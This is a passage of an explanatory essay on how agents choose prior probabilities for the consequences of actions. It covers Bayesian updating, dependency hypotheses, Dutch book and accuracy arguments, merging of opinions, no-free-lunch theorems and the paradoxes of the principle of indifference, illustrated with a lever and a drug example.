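# Choosing prior probabilities for the consequences of actions: simplicity, indifference and intuition

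## What is a prior over the consequences of an action, and why does it matter?

A prior probability, or prior, is the probability an agent gives to a hypothesis before taking a given body of evidence into account. Decision theory, which studies how agents ought to choose, needs priors about what each action would lead to. Someone who judges her options by their consequences must estimate how likely each option is to lead to each result, and she can never learn all of these probabilities from observation. She doesn't see what would have followed from the option she rejects, and many effects of the option she takes will come too late for her to notice.

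Philosophers and statisticians have proposed several rules for choosing a prior. Occam's razor gives simpler hypotheses higher probability, the principle of indifference gives each possibility equal probability, and a third approach relies on what people find plausible. These rules can give different probabilities for the same consequence, and the difference can change which action comes out best.

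### Actions, outcomes and expected value

An action is something the agent can do. An outcome is a way things might turn out that she cares about for its own sake. States are the facts outside her control that affect which outcome follows from an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates these terms with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. She values staying dry while carrying an umbrella at 5, getting wet at 0, and staying dry with her hands free at 10.

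An action's expected value, which most of the literature calls expected utility, is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Taking an umbrella might be worth 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. If the probability of rain is 0.6, leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is the better choice.

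If her values stay the same but the probability of rain falls to 0.4, leaving the umbrella is worth 6, and she should leave it. The two options are equally good when the probability is 0.5. Two walkers who want the same things can therefore act differently without either making an arithmetic mistake. The size of the values also matters, not just their order. If getting wet rates 2, the encumbered walk 4 and the free dry walk 8, the ranking of outcomes is unchanged, but when the probability of rain is 0.6, leaving the umbrella is now worth 4.4 and taking it is worth 4.

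Decision theorists usually interpret these probabilities as credences, or degrees of confidence. Some prefer objective chances, or the confidence that the agent's evidence warrants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four problems for expected value: infinite or unbounded value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Imprecision matters for priors because a walker who cannot settle on one probability of rain may have no single expected value to act on.

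### How evidence changes a prior

Bayes' rule governs the step from prior to posterior, the posterior being the probability of a hypothesis after the agent has updated on the evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Here P(H) is the prior and P(H | E) the posterior. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Statisticians call it the likelihood of the hypothesis. Easwaran (2011), in *Bayesianism II*, rightly finds this name confusing, because P(E | H) does not measure how likely the hypothesis is. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, which is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the rival hypotheses.

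*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) uses the example of a coin that lands heads with probability either 2/3 or 1/3. Suppose an agent gives each hypothesis a prior of 1/2 and then sees one toss land heads. Multiplying each prior by the probability of heads under that hypothesis gives 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 for the first and 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 for the second. These sum to 1/2, so the posterior of the first hypothesis is (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3. If the agent instead sees three heads in a row, it is 8/9.

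A second agent sees the same three tosses but starts with a prior of only 1/10 for the heads-favouring hypothesis. She ends at 8/17, or about 0.47, and still thinks the coin slightly more likely to favour tails. Three further heads would raise the first agent's probability to about 0.98 and hers to about 0.88. The two agents converge because the hypotheses assign different probabilities to heads on every toss.

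When two hypotheses give the evidence the same probability, Bayes' rule multiplies both priors by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* treats this preservation of ratios as the essence of updating. It is also the source of much of the difficulty in assigning probabilities to consequences.

A prior is relative to a particular update, since the posterior from one update becomes the prior for the next. Hutter suggests that one can obtain a person's working prior by taking some earlier prior and updating it on all her past experience, but that earlier prior still has to be chosen. An agent can use the axioms of probability to compute posteriors from a prior, but the axioms don't determine the prior itself. Suppose someone has seen a hundred ravens, all of them black. On some consistent priors she should now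 be more confident that the next raven will be black, and on others she should be less confident. Philosophers call the search for further constraints the problem of the priors. Subjective Bayesians think that there are no constraints beyond consistency, while objective Bayesians look for more.

### Hypotheses about what would follow

An ordinary hypothesis about the world, such as "this coin favours heads", describes how things are, whatever the agent does. A hypothesis about consequences specifies, for each available action, what would happen if she took it, including the actions she will not take.

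David Lewis built a theory of choice on such hypotheses, which he called dependency hypotheses, in *Causal decision theory* (1981). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, each one specifies in full detail whether and how the agent's present acts would influence each thing that matters to her. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, write a dependency hypothesis as a set of conditionals, one for each option, of the form "if she did this, that outcome would come about". Where chance plays a part, each conditional gives the chances of the various outcomes instead. To find an action's expected value, the agent multiplies its value under each hypothesis by her probability for that hypothesis, then adds up the results.

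The encyclopedia's entry on causal decision theory describes a student who forgets to think this way. He reasons that he will either pass the exam or fail it, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases, so he had better not study. He has treated passing as a fixed fact, although studying affects it. With two actions and two results, he should have considered four hypotheses about what each action would lead to. The weights below are invented for illustration.

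| Hypothesis | If he studies | If he does not | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying makes the difference | pass | fail | 0.4 |
| He passes either way | pass | pass | 0.3 |
| He fails either way | fail | fail | 0.2 |
| Studying wears him out | fail | pass | 0.1 |

Suppose a pass is worth 10 and studying itself is worth −2. Studying leads to a pass with probability 0.7, so its expected value is 7 − 2 = 5. Not studying leads to a pass with probability 0.4, for an expected value of 4, so he should study.

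Suppose he studies and passes. The result eliminates the last two rows. The first two now have probabilities of about 0.57 and 0.43, the same ratio of four to three as before. He has learned that studying did not ruin his chances, but whether he should think it helped still depends entirely on his prior, because both remaining hypotheses predicted a pass and differ only about what would have happened if he had gone to the cinema.

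The student could still get other evidence by looking at classmates who did not study, or by not studying for the next exam. The first method assumes that the classmates resemble him, and the second assumes that the next exam resembles this one. He has to give whichever assumption he uses some prior weight as well. He must also distinguish influence from correlation. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that it will land heads again, although the first toss does not affect the second. Similarly, students who study may do better partly because they were stronger students to begin with.

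Evidential decision theorists, who assess an action by what it would be evidence for, calculate with ordinary conditional probabilities instead of Lewis's hypotheses. The two methods agree in most everyday decisions, but they give different results in some puzzle cases where the agent's choice is evidence about a state that the choice cannot influence.

### The lever

A lever has been pressed three times, with a good result each time. An agent must decide whether to press it a fourth time. Pressing brings +1 if it works and −3 if it does harm, and not pressing brings 0.

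Let *p* be her probability that the fourth press works. The expected value of pressing is then

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−3) = 4*p* − 3.

This is greater than zero only if *p* is greater than 3/4. At exactly 3/4 she has no reason to prefer either option, and below it she should leave the lever alone. Any choice between a fixed alternative and a gamble with two results has such a threshold. It equals the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible loss and gain, which here is 3 / (3 + 1).

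Three good results out of three do not show that *p* exceeds 3/4. Suppose an agent takes only two hypotheses seriously, one on which every press works and another on which the first three presses work and the fourth harms. Both give the results so far a probability of 1, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio between the hypotheses' probabilities unchanged. The agent should therefore press if and only if her prior for the first hypothesis was more than three times her prior for the second. If instead each press has some fixed but unknown chance of working, every success counts in favour of the higher chances, as the tosses did with the coin.

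The example is simpler than most real decisions in that the result of not pressing is 0 under every hypothesis, so the agent is uncertain only about the result of pressing.

### Three rules for choosing a prior

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue in *Winning isn't enough* that "good performance" by itself gives an agent very little guidance on how to form beliefs, and that the agent must also turn to principles such as Occam's razor or the principle of indifference.

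An agent following Occam's razor gives less weight to hypotheses with more fundamental entities or more complicated laws. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) describe an older, harsher version, which is to keep only the simplest theory that fits the observations, and contrast it with Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits. A simplicity prior is a compromise between the two, in which the agent keeps all the hypotheses but gives the simpler ones more weight.

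Under the principle of indifference, an agent must give mutually exclusive possibilities equal probability when her evidence is symmetric between them, so that she has no more reason to believe one than another. If she knows only that a coin has two sides, she must give heads a probability of 1/2. Greaves observes in *Cluelessness* that any other number would seem unacceptably arbitrary.

An agent can also rely on intuition, giving more weight to hypotheses that people find natural or plausible. How much to trust intuition seems to depend on the subject. *Winning isn't enough* contrasts gut judgements of other people's character, which psychology gives some reason to trust, with gut judgements about the stock market. The other rules may themselves be based on intuition. *The Problem of the Priors*, from the online textbook Skillful Reasoning, counts the preference for simple explanations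 among our common-sense intuitions.

The three rules give different probabilities that the lever will work on the fourth press, so agents with the same values and record of earlier presses may disagree about whether to press it.

### Predicting and comparing

An agent can use a prior for two different tasks. One is to predict what she will observe, such as tomorrow's weather or the colour of the next raven. Rathmanner and Hutter hold that, for purely practical purposes, only prediction matters. They argue that models of the world are useful because they predict future observations, including discoveries about the past, and good predictions allow good decisions. This is reasonable as long as the agent will eventually observe the things she cares about. In the lever case, if she presses the lever, she sees whether the result is +1 or −3.

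The other task is to compare options whose remote effects she will never observe. Greaves gives the example of stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. The pause slightly delays other people's journeys, and a delay of seconds can change which child a couple conceives. Everything that child goes on to do, and everything that follows from it, is then a consequence of stopping. Stopping might therefore cause or prevent some large event in a later century. The passer-by will be dead by then, and even a historian living at the time would see only the course of events that followed from what the passer-by actually did.

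Clifton and DiGiovanni raise the same problem for anyone who wants to judge a way of making decisions by its track record. People who care about the whole future have never observed one of their decisions turning out well by that standard. They have observed only proxies, which are nearer-term results that they hope correlate with the distant ones, and they need assumptions about how the two are related to draw conclusions about what they care about.

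The lever example also illustrates this if we suppose that any harm from a press comes a hundred years later, and that the three good results were only what the agent could see by the same evening. The hypothesis that the lever is harmless and the hypothesis that every press does damage a century later both predict those three results, and both predict that a fourth press will look just as good by evening. Two agents could therefore agree about everything either will ever observe and still disagree about whether to press, because they started with different priors about what happens after they die.

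## Can consistency, success or more evidence choose the prior?

Consistency, past success and further evidence each rule out some ways of forming beliefs, but they usually don't settle the choice between Occam's razor, indifference and intuition. They would settle it if only one prior were consistent, if one had a better track record than its rivals, or if enough evidence would bring everyone to the same view wherever they began. But two agents who disagree about the lever can usually both be consistent, have equally good track records and learn from the same evidence, and still disagree.

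### Consistency

A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the person who accepts them but together guarantee her a loss. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone has a credence of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation. She regards 51 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true, and for a bet that pays $1 if it is false. A bookmaker who sells her both takes $1.02 and pays out $1, so she loses two cents whatever happens. If both credences were 0.49, he would buy the two bets from her for 98 cents and collect $1, so she would again lose two cents.

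An agent's credences should add up to 1, as the axioms of probability require. If they violate the axioms, she is open to some kind of Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees her a loss. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955, roughly that no finite set of bets at her own prices guarantees her a loss if her credences obey the axioms.

Philosophers disagree about what this proves. She can refuse to bet, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a bookmaker who took the opposite side of each bet would hand her a sure gain. Ramsey and de Finetti, who developed the argument, took violations of the axioms to be a kind of inconsistency. A newer argument is based on the accuracy of credences instead of betting losses. One common measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared gaps between each credence and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). Whichever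 claim is true, credences of 0.51 and 0.51 get a penalty of 0.49² + 0.51² = 0.5002, while 0.5 and 0.5 get 0.5, so she would do better to switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives a general theorem that, for a wide class of accuracy measures, any set of credences that violates the axioms is less accurate in every possible case than some set that obeys them. No set that obeys the axioms is less accurate than another set in every possible case.

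Consistency cannot choose a prior because of the second half of that theorem. An agent who gives 0.9 to the next press of the lever working and 0.1 to it doing harm obeys the axioms, and so does an agent who reverses those probabilities. The first should press the lever, and the second should leave it alone. The first agent's penalty is 0.02 if the press works and 1.62 if it does harm, and the second's is the reverse. Judging which of them will probably be more accurate therefore requires a probability that the press will work.

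Complete class theorems start from decisions instead of bets. Statisticians call a decision rule admissible if no alternative does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, showed that under weak conditions, any rule that is optimal under no prior can be replaced by one that is optimal under some prior and carries no more risk in any state. The essay *Complete Class* illustrates this with two possible worlds. One option is worth 2 in both worlds, another is worth 1 in the first and 10 in the second, and a third is worth 10 in the first and 1 in the second. Tossing a fair coin between the last two has an expected value of 5.5 in either world. The safe option is therefore inadmissible, so nobody should take it, and no prior makes it the best choice.

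This constraint applies even to agents who would refuse to bet with a bookmaker. But both remaining options are admissible. The one that pays 10 in the first world is best for an agent who thinks that world more likely than not, and the other is best for an agent who thinks it less likely. Pressing the lever and not pressing it are also both admissible, since pressing is better if the lever works and worse if it does harm. *Complete Class* describes the theorem as an argument for having "some" prior, with further considerations needed to narrow the choice.

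*Winning isn't enough* adds that even this may claim too much. An agent who avoids dominated strategies (those certain to do worse than some alternative) behaves as if she had a prior. But she may not have consulted one, and the prior we could infer from her behaviour may not match anything she believes. She might even have reasoned with a set of priors.

### A record of success

If many priors are consistent, one could choose among them by how well they work. Clifton and DiGiovanni consider what working well could mean besides avoiding dominated strategies. One possibility is doing well in the long run. Some learning methods provably approach the best achievable performance if the agent keeps trying strategies and sticks with those that have done best. These guarantees assume that she can observe how well each strategy did by the standard she cares about, and that she can always try again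 after a failure. Clifton and DiGiovanni give the prevention of catastrophes caused by advanced AI as a case where these assumptions fail, because people cannot try one policy after another and see which ends well.

"Works best" might instead mean "has worked best so far". A method's past success is a reason to use it again only if whatever made it succeed is still operating. Even a forecaster who relies only on past frequencies has to decide which past cases resemble the present one. She could defend those judgements by their track record, but then she needs a reason to expect that record to continue. Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that at some point she must assign weights to hypotheses about how the world works without deriving those weights from anyone's past performance.

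People also sometimes reject a way of forming beliefs because they dislike what it implies they should do. For example, they may think a theory must be wrong if it leaves them with no idea whether their efforts to do good succeed. Clifton and DiGiovanni accept that intuitions about which actions have good consequences can inform an agent's beliefs. But they object to judging a way of forming beliefs by the behaviour it implies, because an agent who does this is no longer judging actions by their consequences.

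Several readers of the essay doubted that anyone held the view it argued against. One knew of nobody who thought that avoiding dominated strategies settles what to do, and complained that the essay described common mistakes without quoting anyone who made them. The authors replied that they had claimed only that people often defend norms of rationality in this way, as the literature on Dutch books shows, but conceded that they should have given citations. This is a fair criticism of the essay's presentation, but it doesn't affect the argument, because anyone who agrees that avoiding sure losses leaves most decisions open must also agree that an agent needs something more to make them.

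Another reader objected that "winning" is too loose a word for the argument to work. It might include fitting one's beliefs to the evidence and taking good advice, and then no separate principles would be necessary. The authors replied that this looseness was their point, since each precise meaning they had examined was inadequate. Their reply seems right, because someone who counts "believing what the evidence supports" as part of winning still has to say what the evidence supports, and at the lever that depends on the prior.

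### The circle in Occam's razor

Scientists who preferred simple theories have often done well, but their success doesn't show that Occam's razor will keep working. In a reply cited by Clifton and DiGiovanni, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that every success before 8 October 2007 fits two hypotheses equally well: that the razor always works, and that it works until that date and then stops. The second hypothesis is more complicated, but that counts against it only for someone who already accepts the razor.

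As at the lever, Bayes' rule leaves the ratio between two such hypotheses unchanged. After a thousand successes, an agent still thinks the razor is ten times as likely to always work as to stop working tomorrow, if the agent started with that ratio. And a person who expected long runs of success to end could take the razor's record of success as a reason to abandon it.

David Hume raised the general problem in the eighteenth century. When people reason from observed cases to unobserved ones, they assume that nature is uniform, so that the unobserved cases resemble the observed ones. They cannot support this assumption by noting that nature has been uniform so far, because that argument uses the assumption as a premise. Machine learning relies on a similar assumption. Rathmanner and Hutter quote Tom Mitchell's "inductive learning assumption" that a hypothesis that fits a large enough set of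 examples will also fit examples the learner has not seen. They regard it as an implicit part of ordinary reasoning. Perhaps everyone has to accept something like it, but if so, people accept it before they have a track record to support it.

### Merging of opinions

Many Bayesians have been relaxed about the choice of prior because they expect evidence to wash out the differences. The classic result is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Let P and Q be two agents' priors over everything they might observe, and suppose both agents see the same stream of data and update by Bayes' rule. Call Q absolutely continuous with respect to P if Q gives probability 0 to every event to which P gives probability 0. After *n* observations, let *d*ₙ be the largest difference between the two agents' probabilities for any event. If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P,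 then, with probability 1 according to Q,

*d*ₙ → 0 as *n* → ∞.

If P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q, both agents can be sure that they will come to agree.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* simulates the process with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. A sceptic begins with a probability of 1/9 that the next toss will land heads, and an optimist begins with 8/9. After 600 tosses their probabilities for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point. Their largest disagreement about any event has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23, which is a big improvement but still leaves room for argument. (Strictly, a related result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, covers a coin with one fixed bias like this one.)

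The theorem also applies when Q is the process that generates the data. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses it this way for an agent who spreads her prior over several candidate processes. If she gives the true process positive weight, her predictions converge on those she would make if she knew the truth.

Absolute continuity is a demanding condition, and *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that merging essentially requires it. If two agents each give probability 1 to something the other gives probability 0, *d*ₙ may stay at 1 however much data they both see. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, deny that rationality requires absolute continuity. An agent with a large enough space of possibilities must give some of them probability 0, and they see no general answer to the question of which other agents she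 should agree with about what has probability 0.

Even agents who meet the condition can come to disagree more in the short run. In one of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, two people agree that a coin is fair but disagree about an unrelated claim G, to which one gives probability 0.1 and the other 0.9. The coin "matches" G if it lands heads and G is true, or if it lands tails and G is false. Before the toss, both people give a match probability 1/2. They then see the coin land heads, which means it matches exactly when G is true, so their probabilities for a match become 0.1 and 0.9.

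### Actions nobody has tried

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem concerns data that both agents receive, but at the lever, what an agent sees depends on what she does. Suppose the lever has a fixed but unknown chance of working. One agent starts with the beliefs about it that QuantEcon's sceptic has about the coin, and the other starts with the optimist's. Three successful presses raise the sceptic's probability that the next will work from 1/9 to 1/3, and the optimist's from 8/9 to 11/12. Pressing is worthwhile only if that probability is above 3/4, so the optimist presses and the sceptic does not.

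If the sceptic is alone with the lever and can learn about it only by pressing, her probability stays at 1/3, because she stops pressing after three successes. A run of 24 successes from the start would have taken it past 3/4. She could press once more just to find out what happens, but whether the information is worth the risk also depends on her prior, and with some priors an agent never explores.

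For an action that nobody has ever taken, she doesn't have even three results. She can only go by similar actions, and she needs a prior about resemblance, just as the student does when he looks at his classmates. Remote effects are harder still. The merging theorem, as Nielsen and Stewart state it, assumes evidence that eventually settles every question on which the agents have opinions. Damage that appears a century after a press might settle one such question for somebody, but the agent has to choose before then.

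### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning show how little can be learned from data without a prior. David Wolpert published them in the 1990s and interpreted them as showing that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the idea with the example of someone who tries to predict on three successive mornings whether her oatmeal will be tasty.

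The same arithmetic works for three presses of a lever, where a good result is scored 1 and harm 0. A complete account of the lever is a function from the three presses to {0,1}, so there are 2³ = 8 possible accounts. Two methods of prediction both guess 1 for the first press. After that, "Repeat" predicts that each result will be the same as the last one, while "Switch" predicts that it will be the opposite.

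| Results of the three presses | Errors by Repeat | Errors by Switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |

Each method makes no errors on one function, one error on three functions, two errors on another three and three errors on the remaining one. Any other method, even one that ignores the data, would have the same tally. The average is 1.5 errors out of 3, the same as an agent would expect from guessing at random.

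To turn this tally into a claim about how well a method will perform, we have to average over the eight functions. An ordinary average gives each a weight of 1/8, which is a uniform prior. After an agent with this prior sees two good presses, two functions remain, (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0), and they are still equally likely. Her probability that the third press will work is therefore 1/2, as it was before she saw anything. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the general count. With *n* inputs, *k* possible outputs and *m* observations, *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data, and at any unseen input exactly 1/*k* of them give each possible output. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that such a uniform distribution amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

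A different prior breaks the tie. Suppose an agent gives 1/4 each to (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), because she expects levers to behave consistently, and 1/12 to each of the other six functions. After two good presses, her probability that the third will work is 3/4. She expects Repeat to make about 1.2 errors and Switch about 1.8. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that how well an algorithm generalises depends on how closely its assumptions match the actual distribution of functions in the world.

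Rathmanner and Hutter find the uniform assumption absurd for real situations, because the world plainly has structure and people learn from it. Hardly anyone would disagree, but as a justification for a prior, this appeals to the success of past learning. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the same counting argument applies to that appeal. An agent who has solved many prediction problems and wants to infer what the next will be like faces another prediction problem. Under a uniform prior over all possible sequences of problems, the ones she has already solved carry no information about the next.

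Saying that evolution gave us good priors doesn't help either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each of which computes a fixed function from the integers 0–18 to the same range. Each day the creatures receive a number, and only those that return it unchanged survive. After 4, 8 and 11, every survivor returns those three numbers correctly. But if the original population contained all possible functions in equal proportions, only one survivor in 19 will return the next new number correctly, which is no better than chance. Selection favours creatures that generalise well only if simple functions, or others that suit the environment, were more common at the start.

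Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that many standard learning methods take two inputs, the data and a model that states what the user assumes about the problem. Statisticians can prove that such a method does well relative to the model, which is a good reason to prefer it to a method that picks whichever hypothesis fits the data worst. But the user still has to choose the model, just as a Bayesian has to choose a prior.

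An agent therefore needs at least one principle she accepts for some reason other than its performance. Clifton and DiGiovanni call such principles non-pragmatic. They don't think this makes the choice arbitrary, and compare it to ethics. No experiment can refute someone who cares only about her neighbours, but she can still ask whether she finds that view compelling on reflection.

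## What does the principle of indifference require, and when does it contradict itself?

The principle of indifference is an obvious candidate for a rule that an agent could accept without evidence that it has worked before. Leibniz stated it in 1678, and scientists of the next century used it with confidence. In the 1730s astronomers knew of six planets, and all their orbits were tilted by no more than 7.5 degrees from the sun's equator, out of a possible 90. Van Fraassen's *Indifference* recounts that Daniel Bernoulli assumed every tilt was equally likely. On that assumption, the probability of so small a tilt was 1/12 for each planet and about 3 in 10 million for all six together, so Bernoulli concluded that the arrangement was no accident.

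Bernoulli treated every degree of tilt as equally likely. If he had instead treated every direction of an orbit's axis as equally likely, the probability for each planet would have been about 1/117. His conclusion holds either way, but many decisions would depend on which assumption was used.

### The rule

Greaves states the principle formally. Let Q₁, …, Qₙ be mutually exclusive propositions between which an agent's evidence is symmetric, and let Q be the proposition that one of them is true. Then any rational credence function C gives

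C(Qᵢ | Q) = C(Qⱼ | Q) for all *i* and *j*.

If she is certain that one of the propositions is true, each gets a probability of 1/*n*. The condition on Q covers cases where she isn't certain. Someone who thinks a tossed coin will probably roll down a drain must still divide the remaining probability equally between heads and tails.

Greaves takes the term "symmetric evidence" from the philosopher Roger White's 2010 defence of the principle. An agent's evidence is symmetric between two propositions when it gives no more reason to believe one than the other. The clearest case is an agent who has no evidence about which proposition is true.

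In *Justifying the principle of indifference*, Williamson (2018) distinguishes three versions of the principle. The weakest applies only to an agent with no evidence. A stronger version, close to the rule above, applies whenever her evidence would stay the same if the possibilities were swapped. The strongest requires her to use equal probabilities whenever her evidence permits them. Suppose she learns only that the chance of a lever press working is between 0.4 and 0.9. This evidence favours success, so it is not symmetric, but it permits a probability of 1/2, which only the strongest version requires her to use.

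### Arguments for equal probabilities

The simplest argument for the principle is that any other assignment is arbitrary. Greaves imagines an agent who gives one of two possibilities a credence of 0.9 while admitting that she has no reason to favour it. Without something like the principle of indifference, we have no way to criticise her. Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, regards the principle as close to an analytic truth, at least if the probability of a claim measures how much reason one has to believe it. Someone with no reason to prefer either of two claims has as much reason to believe one as the other. He concedes that this treats reasons as quantities that we can always compare.

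The philosopher Mark Kaplan thinks that if an agent has no reason to give one hypothesis a higher probability than another, this is because she has no reason to give either of them any particular probability. On his view, her credence in each should therefore cover the whole range from 0 to 1. Wilcox (2019), in *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference*, calls this the wide interval view and argues against it with two urns. Every ball in one urn is either black or white. The balls in the other may be any of ten colours, including black. The agent knows nothing about the proportions in either urn, and she will win a million dollars if she draws a black ball from the urn she chooses. Most people would choose the urn with two possible colours. This makes sense if the probability of black is 1/2 in that urn and 1/10 in the other. On the wide interval view, both probabilities range from 0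 to 1, so she has no reason to be less confident of drawing black from the ten-colour urn.

Critics have suggested to Wilcox that the intuition comes from tacit knowledge of how people fill urns. He replies that we can stipulate that the agent has no such knowledge. But a reader who follows the stipulation still consults her own intuitions, which may well draw on everything she knows about urns. The preference also supports only a comparison between the urns, since an agent who gave black a probability of 0.6 in one and 0.2 in the other would choose the same way. To get from the comparison to exact numbers, Wilcox appeals to the idea that equal evidence calls for equal attitudes, which is the argument from arbitrariness again.

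*Principles of Indifference* (2019) defends a version of the rule that uses only comparative confidence, and claims that this version is consistent. But an agent at the lever needs to know whether the probability of success exceeds 3/4, and she can't work that out just from being more confident of one thing than another.

Williamson considers an agent who doesn't know which decisions her beliefs will guide, and who wants a general measure of the loss to expect from believing a true proposition to degree *b*. He assumes that full belief in a truth brings no loss, that the loss depends only on *b* and grows as *b* falls, and that losses on independent subjects add up. It follows that the loss is −*k* log *b* for some positive constant *k*.

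Now take two outcomes, "works" and "harms", and set *k* to 1. An agent who believes in success to degree *b* and in harm to degree 1 − *b* has an expected loss, if the chance of success is *p*, of

−*p* log *b* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *b*).

She has no evidence about *p*, so it might be anything from 0 to 1. The formula changes at a constant rate as *p* changes, so it is largest at one of the two ends. If *p* is 1 the loss is −log *b*, and if *p* is 0 it is −log(1 − *b*). Her worst case is the larger of these, which is smallest when *b* is 1/2, where the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With *b* at 0.9, she would lose only 0.11 if success were certain, but 2.30 if harm were certain.

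This seems to get round the earlier result that no consistent prior is less accurate than another in every case, but it relies on a further, very cautious principle, which ranks priors by their worst cases. If the agent learns that the chance of success lies between 0.7 and 0.9, then by the same reasoning she should believe in success to degree 0.7. She should then leave the lever alone, even though pressing it would be better for most of the chances in that range. Williamson prefers to read the argument as about practical losses instead of accuracy. He thinks that the principle goes well beyond the evidence, and that purely epistemic considerations can't support more than fitting one's beliefs to the evidence.

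The calculation also depends on the list of outcomes. For Williamson, this list contains the finest distinctions the agent can express. If she can distinguish only harm from no harm, she should give each a probability of 1/2. If she can also distinguish slight harm from great harm, there are three outcomes, and she should give each 1/3. The total probability of harm then rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although she has no new evidence about the action.

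### One question, several partitions

Philosophers call this the problem of multiple partitions. In an example from Greaves, someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that each book has a cover of a single colour. The principle gives red a probability of 1/2 if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but 1/*n* if you divide them into *n* possible colours. Your evidence seems symmetric in both cases, but the answers conflict for any *n* above 2.

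Some partitions are plainly contrived. In Huemer's example, a stranger has a playing card in his pocket, and the probability that it is the four of clubs should be 1/52. Someone could get 1/6 instead by sorting the cards into threes, fours and everything else, giving the fours 1/3, and then splitting that equally between clubs and the other suits. But in the case of the books, neither partition is particularly natural. Greaves points out that we have no obvious way to decide whether turquoise is a separate colour from blue and green, and suggests that the principle may give no answer in this case.

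An agent who has to act cannot be so relaxed. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to give a patient an untried drug. Giving no drug is worth 0, a slight benefit 2, a great benefit 6, a slight harm −1 and a great harm −5. Whenever she lists benefit or harm as one possibility, she splits its probability evenly between slight and great.

| Possibilities she treats as equally likely | Probability of benefit | Expected value of the drug |
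|---|---|---|
| Helps; harms | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Helps; harms slightly; harms greatly | 1/3 | −0.67 |
| Helps slightly; helps greatly; harms | 2/3 | 1.67 |

She learns nothing about the drug between the top row and the middle row. She only describes the possible harms in more detail, yet now she should withhold the drug. Someone who wanted a particular decision could choose a partition that produces it.

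She could refuse to subdivide some possibilities more finely than others. That would help with the drug, because the table's lower two rows treat benefit and harm differently, but it doesn't help with quantities that vary continuously. Van Fraassen describes a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and asks for the probability that a cube's edge is no longer than 1 cm. If every edge length is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But if every face area is equally likely, the answer is 1/4, because a cube with a 1 cm edge has faces of 1 cm² and the largest possible face is 4 cm². If every volume is equally likely, the answer is 1/8, because the same cube has a volume of 1 cm³ and the largest possible volume is 8 cm³.

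The three answers describe the same cubes, but they differ because equal steps in length are not equal steps in area or volume. Lengthening the edge by 1 cm, from 1 cm to 2 cm, adds 7 cm³ to the volume. Length, area and volume are equally reasonable ways to measure a cube, and Greaves notes that continuous quantities often have several natural measures. Many effects of actions are continuous too. Someone who doesn't know how bad a flood will be could spread probability evenly over its depth or over the area it covers.

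Many philosophers have concluded that we should abandon the principle. Greaves, who wants a restricted form of it for effects that nobody can foresee, thinks this goes too far, because the paradoxes refute only the unrestricted principle and almost any true principle is a special case of some false generalisation. She also cites medical research, where statisticians often begin with a flat prior. She argues that a patient who rejected all indifference reasoning would have no grounds for believing her doctor about the probability that she has a given condition. This is a reasonable objection to rejecting the principle entirely, but after a large trial, many other priors would support much the same advice. Flat priors make the most difference when data are scarce, and the results then also depend most on which quantity the prior is flat over.

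### Replies from symmetry

White thinks the fault lies in our judgements of symmetry, not in the principle. Suppose you judge that your evidence about a book's colour is symmetric between "red" and "not red", and also between "red" and "blue". It would then seem to be symmetric between "not red" and "blue". But blue is only one way of not being red, so you have more reason to expect a book that isn't red than a blue one. At least one of the two judgements must therefore be wrong, and you should reject it before you assign any probabilities.

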